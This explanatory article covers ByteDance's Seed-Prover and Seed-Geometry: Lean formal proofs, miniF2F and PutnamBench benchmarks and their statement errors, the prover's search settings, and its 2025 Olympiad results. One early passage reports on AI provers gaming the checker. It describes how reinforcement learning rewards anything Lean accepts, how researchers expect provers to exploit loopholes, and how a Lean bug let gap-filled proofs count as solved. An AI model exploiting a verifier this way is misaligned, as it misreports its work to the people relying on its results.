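# ByteDance's Seed-Prover: results on miniF2F, PutnamBench and the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

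## Formal proofs in Lean, and what miniF2F, PutnamBench and the Olympiad measure

Seed-Prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In July 2025, ByteDance's Seed AI4Math team reported in *Seed-Prover* (2025) that the system had proved all but one of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of mostly school-level competition problems, and about half of PutnamBench, a harder collection from a university competition. Together with Seed-Geometry, a separate ByteDance geometry program, it also proved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of them before the deadline. A successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, reached 88% on PutnamBench in December 2025.

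### What a Lean proof is

Lean is a programming language and a proof checker. The user writes a theorem in Lean's notation (the formal statement) and then a proof, usually as a list of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what is left to prove, and the proof ends when nothing is left. Definitions and earlier theorems come from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean, so a proof about prime numbers need not begin by defining them.

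Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, give a short example, problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition. The task is to show that for all integers a and b of at least 2 there are positive integers x, y and z with

ab = xy + xz + yz + 1.

The Lean proof sets x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, which leaves four things to prove. The first three are that x, y and z are positive, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, proves each. The fourth is the equation itself. Its right-hand side is now (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1, which the tactic `ring` shows is equal to ab. The only idea in the proof is the choice of x, y and z. On harder problems a prover may need dozens of such ideas, and it has to spell out many steps that a human reader would accept without explanation.

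Tactics are complicated programs and may contain errors, but Lean's kernel, a much smaller program, checks the full logical derivation they produce together against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the derivation, the formal statement follows from the definitions, the stated assumptions and any axioms the proof used. Lean can list those axioms, and for ordinary mathematics there should be at most three, all standard.

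Mistakes can still occur outside the kernel. Lean lets a user leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, and normally warns about it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that could let the tactic `apply?` leave such a gap without the warning. The bug let through at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese prover from spring 2025. ByteDance ran most of its July 2025 tests on Lean 4.14.0, an affected version, but its own interface to Lean, LooKeng, includes extra handling of tactics like `apply?` that is meant to catch false proofs.

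Automatic checking matters as much for training as for testing. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can score a numerical answer by comparing it with the correct one, although a bad argument can still produce the right number. Someone has to read a proof in ordinary language line by line, but human experts are slow and expensive, and AI judges make mistakes. Lean checks proofs automatically, so the reward is 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it does not. If every attempt at a problem fails, though, that problem provides no training signal. Training also rewards anything that passes the checker, even if it is not a real proof, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to find and exploit any loopholes.

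### One step at a time, or the whole proof at once

Early AI provers mostly worked tactic by tactic. *LEAN-GitHub* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical set-up. The model receives the current state of the proof, meaning the known facts and the remaining goal, and proposes 32 possible next tactics. Lean runs them, then the search program picks the most promising of the resulting states and repeats the process, up to 100 times. The main advantage of this method is that it exposes wrong moves immediately. But it wastes a lot of work, because over half of the states that Wu and colleagues saw in long searches were duplicates, often differing only in the names of the hypotheses. The *Seed-Prover* paper also argues that such small steps leave little room for high-level reasoning.

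Whole-proof provers write the entire Lean proof before submitting it. This allows the model to plan, but a single error anywhere makes the attempt fail, and older systems of this kind typically got no feedback from Lean. They began to outperform other provers once models learned to reason at length before writing. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that the longest proof the early whole-proof system Goedel-Prover wrote for miniF2F had about ten lines, while the longest from the later Kimina-Prover had a few hundred. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a more recent prover, gives two further reasons for the shift to whole proofs: they suit reinforcement learning, and a system can sample many of them in parallel. Seed-Prover also writes whole proofs, but it breaks them into lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem) and revises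 them after feedback from Lean.

### The three tests

*miniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) contains 488 formal statements from two American school contests (the AMC and the AIME), the International Mathematical Olympiad, and high-school and undergraduate courses. They are split equally into a validation set and a test set of 244 each. Tsoukalas (2024) wrote in a Lean community forum that many teams had used the validation set for more than evaluation, so test set results are safer to compare. The problems range in difficulty from routine algebra to Olympiad level. Many of the original problems require a numerical answer, but the Lean version often states it, so the prover only has to confirm it.

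PutnamBench is harder. Its problems come from the William Lowell Putnam competition, the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. Contestants have two three-hour sessions to solve twelve problems worth 120 points in total, and the median score is typically zero. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, the benchmark keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so a model can be tested on proving the theorem with the answer supplied or on finding the answer too. Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote the statements by hand and point out that no formal proofs of them existed, so a model could not have memorized one, though it may well have been trained on English solutions, which have circulated for decades.

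The size of PutnamBench keeps changing. It had 640 Lean problems in 2024. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) used 644 in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* and noted a later extension to 658, while ByteDance counted 657 in July 2025. According to *Aleph prover* (2025), Logical Intelligence's report on its own prover, the total then stood at 660 until the twelve problems of the 2025 competition brought it to 672. The number of problems solved is therefore a better guide to small differences between systems than the percentage.

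The International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world contest for school students, has six problems worth 7 points each. Human graders mark the scripts and can give partial credit, which a Lean checker cannot do. The problems are new every year, so no prover can have trained on them, but there are so few that luck on a single problem can change the result a lot. A Lean prover cannot start until someone has translated the problem into Lean. Lean lacks the support needed for much of olympiad geometry, so ByteDance built Seed-Geometry.

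### Attempts and earlier scores

Results on the two benchmarks are often reported as Pass@k, the share of problems a system solves when it gets k independent attempts at each. Suppose a test has three problems, and a prover succeeds in half of its attempts at the first, 2% of its attempts at the second and none at the third. With one attempt at each, its expected score is (0.5 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 17%. With 64 attempts at each, it is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, of solving the second, so the same model's expected score rises to about 58%. Lean rejects failed attempts automatically, so nobody has to search through the 64 for a correct proof.

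Gains shrink as the number of attempts grows. Wu and colleagues report that the original DeepSeek-Prover solved 30.0% of the miniF2F test set with one attempt, 46.3% with 64 and 50.0% with 65,536, so the final thousandfold increase added less than four percentage points. The number of attempts, k, also doesn't measure computation on its own, since one attempt may be a few lines of Lean or many pages of reasoning.

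Scores rose quickly in the year before Seed-Prover. In July 2024, Wu and colleagues' prover had the top score on the miniF2F test set, 54.5%, and solved 5 of the 640 PutnamBench problems. In June 2025, Cao and colleagues reported 80.7% on miniF2F and 24 of 644 on PutnamBench. The best earlier results in ByteDance's comparison are Kimina-Prover's 92.2% on the miniF2F test set and Goedel-Prover-V2's 86 of 657 (13%) on PutnamBench. That left little room for improvement on miniF2F, but most of PutnamBench was still unsolved. At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had used Lean to solve three problems.

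### When the formal statement is wrong

All these scores depend on accurate translation of the problems into Lean, because the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the original competition problem. Translation errors are easy to make. For instance, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers cannot go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A translator who forgets such conventions can produce a statement that is easier than the original, different from it, or false.

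The most thorough audit of miniF2F is the one by Ospanov and colleagues, who went through all 488 problems by hand. They found discrepancies between the English and the Lean version in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen statements were impossible to prove as written, 13 of them in the test set. One of these concerns a real number r with

∛r + 1/∛r = 3,

and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. With the cube root taught in school this is true. The Lean version used Mathlib's general power function, which follows a more advanced definition, and for a negative r it returns half the cube root of |r|. The assumption then also holds for r = −(3 + √5)³, roughly −143.6. Since r³ and 1/r³ are both negative in that case, their sum cannot be 5778, and the theorem is false.

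Errors that made problems easier were more common. In the test set, Ospanov and colleagues classed 40 statements as simplified and another 45 as excessively simplified. In one problem, the endless nested root √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9 and the task is to find x, which is 72. The Lean version required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), leaving out the last step of solving for x. To measure the effect of such errors, they ran several provers with 32 attempts per problem on the old statements and on a corrected set that still supplies the answers. The table gives their results for Goedel-Prover-V2.

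| miniF2F test statements | Number | Proved before correction | Proved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 244 | 82.0% | 74.2% |
| Unprovable as written | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| Simplified | 40 | 37 | 33 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 42 | 36 |

The overall score fell by 19 problems, or about eight points. If the three groups do not overlap, they explain a net loss of only two problems, so most of the drop must come from other changes to the statements or from chance variation between runs. This is a reason not to attribute the whole drop to oversimplified problems.

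Because 13 statements in the uncorrected test set are unprovable, a perfect prover could solve at most 231 of 244, or 94.7%. Any higher score, including Seed-Prover's, must come from a version in which at least some of those statements had been repaired. Several such versions exist. According to the *MiniF2F* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the version Google DeepMind used for AlphaProof has all known false statements removed and many others strengthened to match the English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on seven variants and counted the faults for which they had a machine-checked certificate. They found none in two variants and as many as 13 in another, with eight in each of the two versions that Ospanov and colleagues had corrected. Papers often don't say which variant they used, so differences of a few points between their scores are hard to interpret.

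Nobody seems to have audited PutnamBench as systematically. Its known errors were largely found when provers ran into trouble. Logical Intelligence had found 15 faulty statements this way by December 2025, and its *Aleph prover* (2026) raises the number to 28, about 4% of the benchmark. The maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Li and colleagues proved two statements false in the copy they used. One was problem B3 of 2017, which asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational for a certain function f. The translator had written `f 1/2`, which Lean reads as f(1) divided by 2.

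These finds probably understate the problem, especially for statements that are too easy. A false statement draws attention because the prover keeps failing, but one that is too easy yields a proof, so there is little reason to look at it again. False statements also lower scores, while overly easy ones raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 provably defective statements from four datasets. Two provers had solved none of them before the repairs; afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. When the researchers tested provers on a version of another benchmark, ProofNet, in which people had restored missing conditions, the scores fell.

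## How the first Seed-Prover searches for proofs, and its benchmark scores

Seed-Prover combines a language model with a search procedure that controls how many proofs the model writes and what information it is given before each one. The procedure has three settings, which take from about an hour to several days per problem. Seed-Prover's benchmark scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which setting was used.

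### Proofs built from lemmas

Seed-Prover first writes useful intermediate steps as separate lemmas, then writes a main theorem that applies them. Most whole-proof models instead put all the steps inside a single theorem. The *Seed-Prover* paper illustrates its approach with a trivial theorem, 1 + 2 = 3. The lemmas are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. The tactic `ring` proves each lemma, and the main theorem uses `linarith` to combine them into the result.

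In the conventional version, the same two facts are proved inside the theorem, so an error in the second usually means losing the first as well. In the lemma version, Lean compiles each piece separately, so it can accept the first lemma and reject the second. This shows what has been proved and what still needs work. The system can also reuse the first lemma in a later attempt, even one that takes a different route to the theorem.

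For each difficult problem, Seed-Prover keeps a lemma pool containing the lemmas from all its attempts, along with each lemma's proof, difficulty and dependencies on other lemmas. It can search the pool for lemmas relevant to the current attempt or pick out the ones that were hardest to prove.

The paper has no experiment that compares the lemma format with ordinary whole proofs using the same amount of compute, so it is hard to say how much the format contributes. Hilbert, a prover from Apple and UC San Diego that also splits theorems into smaller goals, provides some indirect evidence. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, report that its miniF2F score rose from 75% without splitting to 98.4% when it could split a problem and then split the pieces again. But splitting also let the system call its models many more times, so not all of the gain is due to the splitting itself.

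### Training

ByteDance trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 if it didn't, and a penalty for starting on the main theorem without writing lemmas first. As training went on, the team raised the difficulty and quality of the problems and the maximum length of the model's output. The problems came from public datasets and from ByteDance's own translations into Lean.

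The model learns little from problems that are too easy or too hard. ByteDance dropped any problem that the model proved in more than a quarter of its attempts. When a problem was too hard to prove in one pass, a component called the proposer generated easier variants, which went into the training set.

Earlier provers usually trained on the formal statement alone. Seed-Prover's training prompts also included, at random, hints or full proofs in ordinary language, lemmas that had succeeded or failed, earlier failed attempts, summaries of those attempts, and Lean's error messages. The model receives the same kinds of material during a search, so it has to be trained to use them.

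Later work on another prover suggests that such practice matters. *Compile to Compress* (2026) started from Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that solved 41 PutnamBench problems with 256 fresh attempts at each. Extra training on its own successful proofs raised the total only to 44. A version also trained to repair failed proofs, and allowed to repair them during the test, solved 104 with the same number of attempts. Because both the training and the search changed, the comparison doesn't show which contributed more.

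### The light setting

In the light setting, Seed-Prover makes 8 to 16 separate attempts at a problem, with a limit of 8 to 16 revisions on each. Before each revision, the model receives Lean's error messages and its own summary of what it has tried. Some revisions only repair Lean syntax, while others replace the whole plan of the proof. ByteDance calls n attempts with up to m revisions each an n × m budget and counts it as n times m generated proofs, so light budgets range from 64 proofs (8 × 8) to 256 (16 × 16). According to the July 2025 announcement by ByteDance Seed (2025), an 8 × 8 search finishes within an hour.

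ByteDance's example of the benefit is Problem 2 of the 2022 Olympiad, which asks for every function f on the positive real numbers such that, for each x, exactly one y satisfies xf(y) + yf(x) ≤ 2. The light setting proves it with 64 to 256 generated proofs. Without revision, the model needed 8,192 attempts. If that means a fresh attempt succeeds about once in 8,192 tries, then 256 fresh attempts would have had a chance of only

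1 − (1 − 1/8192)²⁵⁶ ≈ 3%.

By ByteDance's count, revision made this problem 32 to 128 times cheaper.

That count treats every generated proof as equally expensive, but a revision costs more because the model also has to process the failed proof and the error messages. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, estimate the work with a simple formula. If the model reads m tokens (pieces of text) and writes a tokens, each new token has to take account of everything before it, so the total is roughly

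ma + a(a + 1)/2.

Their figures for Goedel-Prover-V2 give about 170 million for a first attempt (m ≈ 285, a ≈ 18,400) and about 480 million, or 2.8 times as much, for a second revision (m ≈ 8,300, a ≈ 23,800). ByteDance did not publish these figures for Seed-Prover. Even if each of its generated proofs took three times as much compute as a fresh attempt, the light setting would still have used about 11 to 43 times less compute on this problem.

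The saving will not be as large everywhere. *Compile to Compress* uses a simple probability model to show that revision beats starting again only when the chance of repairing a failed proof is higher than the chance that a fresh one succeeds. A fresh proof had a tiny chance of succeeding on the 2022 problem, but the chance is higher on easier problems. In the paper's tests on miniF2F, the retrained model tried 26 problems that Goedel-Prover-V2 could solve with between 5 and 64 attempts. It solved 20 of them by fresh attempts and only 16 by repeated revision. On the 38 problems that Goedel-Prover-V2 had not solved in 64 attempts, fresh attempts solved 4, revision 5, and a random mixture of the two 7. These numbers are small, but they fit the light setting's design, which uses several separate chains of revisions instead of one long one. If the first proof in a chain rests on a wrong idea,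 later revisions can inherit it.

### The medium and heavy settings

The medium setting adds a second search inside the first. The outer search writes a proof of the whole problem and revises it, as in the light setting. When the outer search proposes a difficult lemma and fails to prove it, an inner search tries to prove that lemma alone with an 8 × 8 budget. For example, if a proof contains ten lemmas and Lean rejects three, the inner search can generate up to 3 × 64 = 192 proofs for those three. If it proves at least one, that result goes into the prompt and the outer search continues. The process takes several hours to several days, and the finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.

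With the medium setting, Seed-Prover proved Problem 6 of the 2003 Olympiad, which is rated 35 on the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale, an informal measure of how hard problems are for human contestants. But human difficulty is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to prove in Lean. Seed-Prover also needed the medium setting for Problem 1 of 2024, rated only 5, while the light setting was enough for the 2022 problem, rated 15.

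The medium setting goes deeper into a proof that the model has already outlined, which helps little if the outline is wrong. The heavy setting therefore starts by exploring the problem without a plan. The proposer suggests 10 to 50 properties at a time that might hold. For an equation with an unknown function f, it might guess that f is increasing, or periodic, or never takes the same value twice. Repeated calls build up a pool of about 5,000 conjectures.

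Seed-Prover then tries to prove or refute every conjecture with the light setting. Proved conjectures move to the lemma pool, where they can help settle the rest and prompt new conjectures. This stage would take 320,000 generated proofs if all 5,000 conjectures used up the smallest light budget, but many are presumably settled sooner. After several days, the pool holds a few thousand facts about the problem.

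Most of these facts do not help with the final proof, so the system ranks them. It discards lemmas that have very short proofs or that a language model rates as irrelevant. It favors lemmas that it rarely managed to prove, because ByteDance found that these were often crucial. It then uses a few hundred of the highest-ranked lemmas in a final search with the medium setting.

Problem 2 of the 2017 Olympiad, rated 40, fell to this method. It asks for all functions on the real numbers with

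f(f(x)f(y)) + f(x + y) = f(xy),

and the usual solution depends on showing that f never takes the same value twice (with one trivial exception), which is just the kind of property the proposer guesses. Earlier systems that translate an informal solution into Lean have to start with a solution. *Seed-Prover* argues that broad guessing can also work on problems that the model cannot solve in ordinary language. The 2017 problem and three from the 2025 Olympiad are its evidence that the heavy setting reaches further than the medium one, but the paper does not test whether the same computation spent on a longer medium search would have done as well.

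### The July 2025 scores

ByteDance generally started with a setting that used less compute, then used one with more on the problems still unsolved. The table shows the results alongside the best earlier ones in ByteDance's comparison.

| Benchmark | Seed-Prover | Most expensive setting used | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F validation set | 244 of 244 | Medium; heavy for one problem | 90.6% (DeepSeek-Prover-V2) |
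| miniF2F test set | 243 of 244 | Medium; heavy failed on the last problem | 92.2% (Kimina-Prover) |
| PutnamBench | 331 of 657 | Medium | 86 of 657 (Goedel-Prover-V2) |
| Past Olympiad problems | 121 of 155 | Heavy for recent years, medium for older ones | none given |
| CombiBench | 30 of 100 | Medium | 10% (DeepSeek-Prover-V2) |
| MiniCTX-v2 | 81.8% | Light | 44.3% (o4-mini) |

On PutnamBench, the light setting solved 201 problems, and the medium setting solved another 130. The light result is the fairer one to compare with Goedel-Prover-V2's 86, because that model had 184 attempts at each problem, with up to two revisions of each attempt, and Seed-Prover's light setting generated at most 256 proofs per problem. Seed-Prover still solved more than twice as many problems, so search time cannot explain its whole lead. Model size might explain some of it, but ByteDance has not disclosed the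 model's size.

The past Olympiad problems came mostly from miniF2F and from Compfiles, another public collection of formal problems. Contest organizers put the easiest problems first on each of the two days, so Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest and 3 and 6 the hardest. Seed-Prover proved 47 of 55 easy problems, 47 of 56 medium ones and 27 of 44 hard ones. By subject, it proved 72 of 85 in algebra, 42 of 55 in number theory and 7 of 14 in combinatorics (these totals leave out one problem). The overall rate was 78%, partly because the set had many algebra problems and few in combinatorics. Weighting the three subjects equally would give about 70%, although 14 combinatorics problems are too few for a precise estimate.

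Results on CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, suggest the same weakness. The problems often introduce new definitions, which the prover has to work with before it can prove anything. The exact score is uncertain. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance's paper on the next version, lists 39% for the first version's medium setting instead of 30%, and warns of significant errors in the benchmark's formal statements.

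MiniCTX-v2 is closer to everyday work in Lean. Its theorems come from real formalization projects, in areas from mathematical analysis to high-energy physics, and rely on definitions and lemmas specific to each project. All date from after November 2024, so the model is less likely to have seen them in training. The 81.8% is a strong result for the lightest setting, but the comparison with o4-mini, OpenAI's general model, is uneven because o4-mini had eight attempts per theorem, while even the smallest light budget allows 64 generated proofs.

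Some of the hardest problems that Seed-Prover solved in miniF2F came from the AMC, whose questions are multiple-choice. One gives the polynomial

z⁶ − 10z⁵ + Az⁴ + Bz³ + Cz² + Dz + 16

and says that all its roots are positive integers, possibly repeated. The task is to find B. A student knows from Vieta's formulas, which link a polynomial's coefficients to its roots, that the six roots add up to 10 and multiply to 16. They must be 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which gives B = −88. In Lean, the prover first has to establish that the polynomial has six roots when repetitions count, and then derive the formulas in a usable form. Another of these problems asks how many solutions tan(2x) = cos(x/2) has between 0 and 2π. A sketch of the two graphs shows five, but a formal proof has to show that each crossing exists and that there are no others.

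### Whether miniF2F is saturated

The *Seed-Prover* paper says that the system "saturates" miniF2F, which is a fair description of its large searches, since they left only one test problem unsolved. This was Algebra Problem 6 from the shortlist of candidate problems for the 2007 Olympiad. The task is to prove that a₁²a₂ + a₂²a₃ + … + a₁₀₀²a₁ is less than 12/25 for any 100 non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1. Two months later, Hilbert scored 99.2% overall but also failed on this problem.

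Another system proved the shortlist problem in June 2026. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which writes a plan of lemmas and revises it when some of them fail. It proved 242 of the 244 test problems with one plan each, revised up to eight times. For the last two, including the shortlist problem, the researchers gave it several new attempts and proofs in ordinary language written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They believe it is the first Lean prover to solve all 244. The shortlist statement was therefore provable, at least in their copy of the benchmark, so a faulty translation probably didn't cause Seed-Prover's failure.

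But the 99.6% is much less useful for comparing Seed-Prover with other models, because their budgets differ so much. Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 92.6% with 1,024 attempts per problem, and Delta Prover, an earlier ByteDance system, reached 95.9% with 16,384. Seed-Prover could spend days on one problem, and ByteDance later gave the medium setting's budget as 18 H20-days per problem (one H20-day is a day of computation on one Nvidia H20 chip). *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, lists the medium setting's budget as having no fixed total and warns against reading its table of miniF2F scores as a ranking. Some rivals also had large budgets. The survey gives an upper limit of roughly 42,000 attempts for Kimina-Prover's 92.2%.

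The paper doesn't give a miniF2F score for the light setting, which makes comparison harder. Outsiders can't run the test themselves because ByteDance has not released the model.

Many of the problems have also had published solutions for decades, and the formal statements have been online since 2021, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. To test for this, Leang and colleagues made two altered versions of each test problem and gave five open provers 32 attempts at each. All five did worse than on the originals. The larger version of Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, and the larger Pythagoras-Prover from 89.8% to 85.0%. These drops are too small for memorized proofs to account for most of the original scores, and some of the altered problems may be harder. Seed-Prover was not among the five, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

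At a small fixed budget, miniF2F still separates models. The next table shows results that Leang and colleagues collected for open provers without revision.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score with 32 attempts | Best score (attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, small | 7 | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, large | 671 | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, small | 8 | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) |
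| Pythagoras-Prover, small | 4 | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large | 32 | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover, large | 32 | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) |

With 32 attempts, the scores span 14 points, and a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) beats one with 671 billion. A larger budget narrows the range to 11 points. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports a higher score, 93.9%, within 32 attempts, but its model can call tools during an attempt, so models given the same number of attempts may use different amounts of computation.

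Few problems still distinguish the best small models, though. Leang and colleagues compared the two Pythagoras-Provers with the two versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 problem by problem. All four models solved 203 of the 244 problems and none solved 22 others, so their results differed on only 19.

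## Five of six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, with Seed-Geometry

ByteDance took part in the 2025 Olympiad at the organizers' invitation. By the July 18 deadline, after three days of work, it had complete proofs of Problems 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a partial solution to Problem 1. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports a score of 30 points out of 42, a silver-medal score that it confirmed with the Olympiad committee. ByteDance completed the proof of Problem 1 after four more days, raising the number of problems solved from four to five. The organizers did not score that proof, according to the *Seed-Prover 1.5* code repository, where ByteDance published its solutions.

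Full points on Problem 1 would have raised Seed-Prover's total to 35, enough for gold in 2025. Later papers sometimes credit it with that score. *Aristotle* (2025), a report by the company Harmonic on its own prover, describes the ByteDance result as gold-medal level, although the official score was five points short of gold.

### The six problems

ByteDance ran the medium and heavy settings in parallel on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5. The medium setting solved Problem 5, but the other three needed the heavy setting, which first builds a large pool of proved facts. The table combines ByteDance's figures with counts of the lemmas and theorems in each published file from *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on shortening Lean proofs.

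| Problem | Subject | Solved with | Search time | Lines of Lean | Lemmas and theorems | Official points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics | Heavy setting | 4 more days after the contest | about 4,000 | 80 | 2 |
| 2 | Geometry | Seed-Geometry | 2 seconds | none | none | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | Heavy setting | 3 days | 2,000 | 52 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | Heavy setting | 3 days | 4,000 | 88 | 7 |
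| 5 | Combinatorics and algebra | Medium setting | 1 day | not given | 14 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | Not solved | – | – | – | 0 |

In Problem 5, two players take turns choosing numbers. One must keep the running total under a limit, and the other must do the same for the total of the squares. The task is to find which limits let each player force a win. ByteDance Seed says that Seed-Prover's proof differs from the known human solutions, though only "slightly" according to the repository.

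Problem 3 concerns functions f on the positive integers such that, for all a and b, f(a) divides the difference between bᵃ and f(b) raised to the power f(a). The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n, and the answer is 4. In Problem 4, each term of an infinite sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself) of the previous term, and the task is to find every possible first term.

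Problem 1, usually among the easiest at an Olympiad, took Seed-Prover the longest. The task is to find how many of n lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any of three given directions, if together the lines cover a triangular grid of points. During the contest, Seed-Prover found the correct construction, which shows that certain numbers of sunny lines are possible, but it had yet to prove that no other numbers are.

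Problem 1 was probably hard partly because the proof had to be written in Lean. A typical solution uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which *Aristotle* points out is obvious from a picture but cumbersome to state and prove formally. Harmonic's system avoided this step with a more algebraic argument about permutations. Seed-Prover's finished file has 4,357 lines, and Gu and colleagues found that it was 16 times as long, in characters, as the corresponding proof in ordinary language. The problem is also in combinatorics, where Seed-Prover was weak on past Olympiad problems.

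### What people and another model did

Human experts translated the problems into Lean before the search began. Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 require an answer as well as a proof, and the Lean statements had to include that answer. Seed1.6-Thinking, a general reasoning model from ByteDance, proposed the candidate answers. On Problem 3, for example, Seed-Prover had to prove that 4 was the smallest constant, but it did not have to find that value. Seed-Prover on its own therefore had an easier task than contestants, who have to find the answers themselves. A wrong candidate would have produced a false statement that no search could prove.

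The Olympiad committee helped with the grading, and the 2 points for Problem 1 must have involved human judgment.

### How Seed-Geometry works

Olympiad geometry is awkward in Lean for much the same reason as Problem 1. Written solutions often rely on the diagram to show that a point lies between two others or on a particular side of a line. In Lean, each such fact needs a proof. Specialized geometry programs can avoid these proofs by working with a diagram. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 gets facts about the arrangement of points from a diagram with numerical coordinates.

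Seed-Geometry uses its own language, in which a problem is a list of construction steps followed by a claim. A person might enter three points A, B and C, the circle through them and the midpoint of BC, then state the claim to prove. A reasoning engine applies a fixed set of geometric rules to the facts in this description, adds the results to those facts, and repeats the process until the rules produce nothing new. If the claim is among the facts by then, the problem is solved.

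On harder problems the list ends before the proof is complete, because the proof needs a point that is not in the original diagram. For example, an engine that could only compare two separate triangles could not prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC, because the original diagram has only one triangle. Adding the midpoint M of BC creates the triangles ABM and ACM. Their sides match in pairs (AB = AC, BM = CM, and AM is shared), so the triangles are congruent and the two angles are equal.

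In that example the extra point is easy to find, but an Olympiad problem may need several, and there are many places to put each one. Seed-Geometry uses a language model to suggest them, in a procedure called beam search:

1. The model proposes a number of possible additions to the diagram.
2. The engine works out what follows from each addition and checks whether the claim is now proved.
3. If it is not, the program keeps the most promising diagrams and discards the rest.
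4. The model proposes further additions to the diagrams that remain, and the cycle repeats.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) shows how much such a search can matter. DeepMind's engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems in its benchmark. On 26 problems that needed extra points, DeepMind's language models solved two when limited to their single most likely suggestion and nine when allowed 32 varied ones. The best single search kept 128 diagrams at a time, with 32 suggestions for each and up to four rounds. The engine has to be fast because each round can produce up to 4,096 suggestions.

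ByteDance also tried having the model write all the extra points at once, but this did much worse than adding them step by step. The company trained another model to estimate how many steps a partial solution still needed, but left it out of the final system because its errors hurt performance in long searches.

There are far too few human-written geometry problems to train such a model, so ByteDance generated 230 million by computer, totaling 38 billion tokens. AlphaGeometry 2 shows one way to do this. A program draws a random diagram, and the engine derives every fact it can. For each fact, the program traces which points the proof used. Points that the proof needs but the fact's statement doesn't mention become examples of useful points to add.

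### Seed-Geometry's benchmark scores

Seed-Geometry solved Problem 2 of the 2025 Olympiad two seconds after receiving the human-written description. The problem was not especially hard for geometry programs. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a system that solved it within 20 seconds, using simple rules instead of a language model to choose points to add to the diagram. On an older set of 30 Olympiad problems, even adding points at random was enough to solve 25.

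The usual benchmark is IMO-AG-50, which covers all 45 geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 Olympiads, with some counted as two for a total of 50. Seed-Geometry solved 43 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, compared with an estimated 40.9 for an average human gold medalist.

Seed-Geometry's one-problem lead over AlphaGeometry 2 is the net result of five differences. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on a later system called InternGeometry, lists where that system's results differ from those of each of the other two. Together, the lists show that only Seed-Geometry solved Problem 1 of 2006 and Problem 6 of both 2018 and 2023. Only AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 5 of 2001 and one half of Problem 4 of 2009, which ByteDance describes as computation problems rather than proofs. AlphaGeometry 2 did not attempt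 the 2006 problem or five others because its language could not express them. Each system solved 42 of the 44 problems that AlphaGeometry 2 did attempt.

ByteDance also reports a larger lead on harder problems from the Olympiad shortlists of 2002 to 2022, where Seed-Geometry solved 22 of 39 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19. But DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry 2 on only 29 shortlist problems, again chosen because the system's language could express them. ByteDance counts the other ten as failures, although AlphaGeometry 2 never attempted them.

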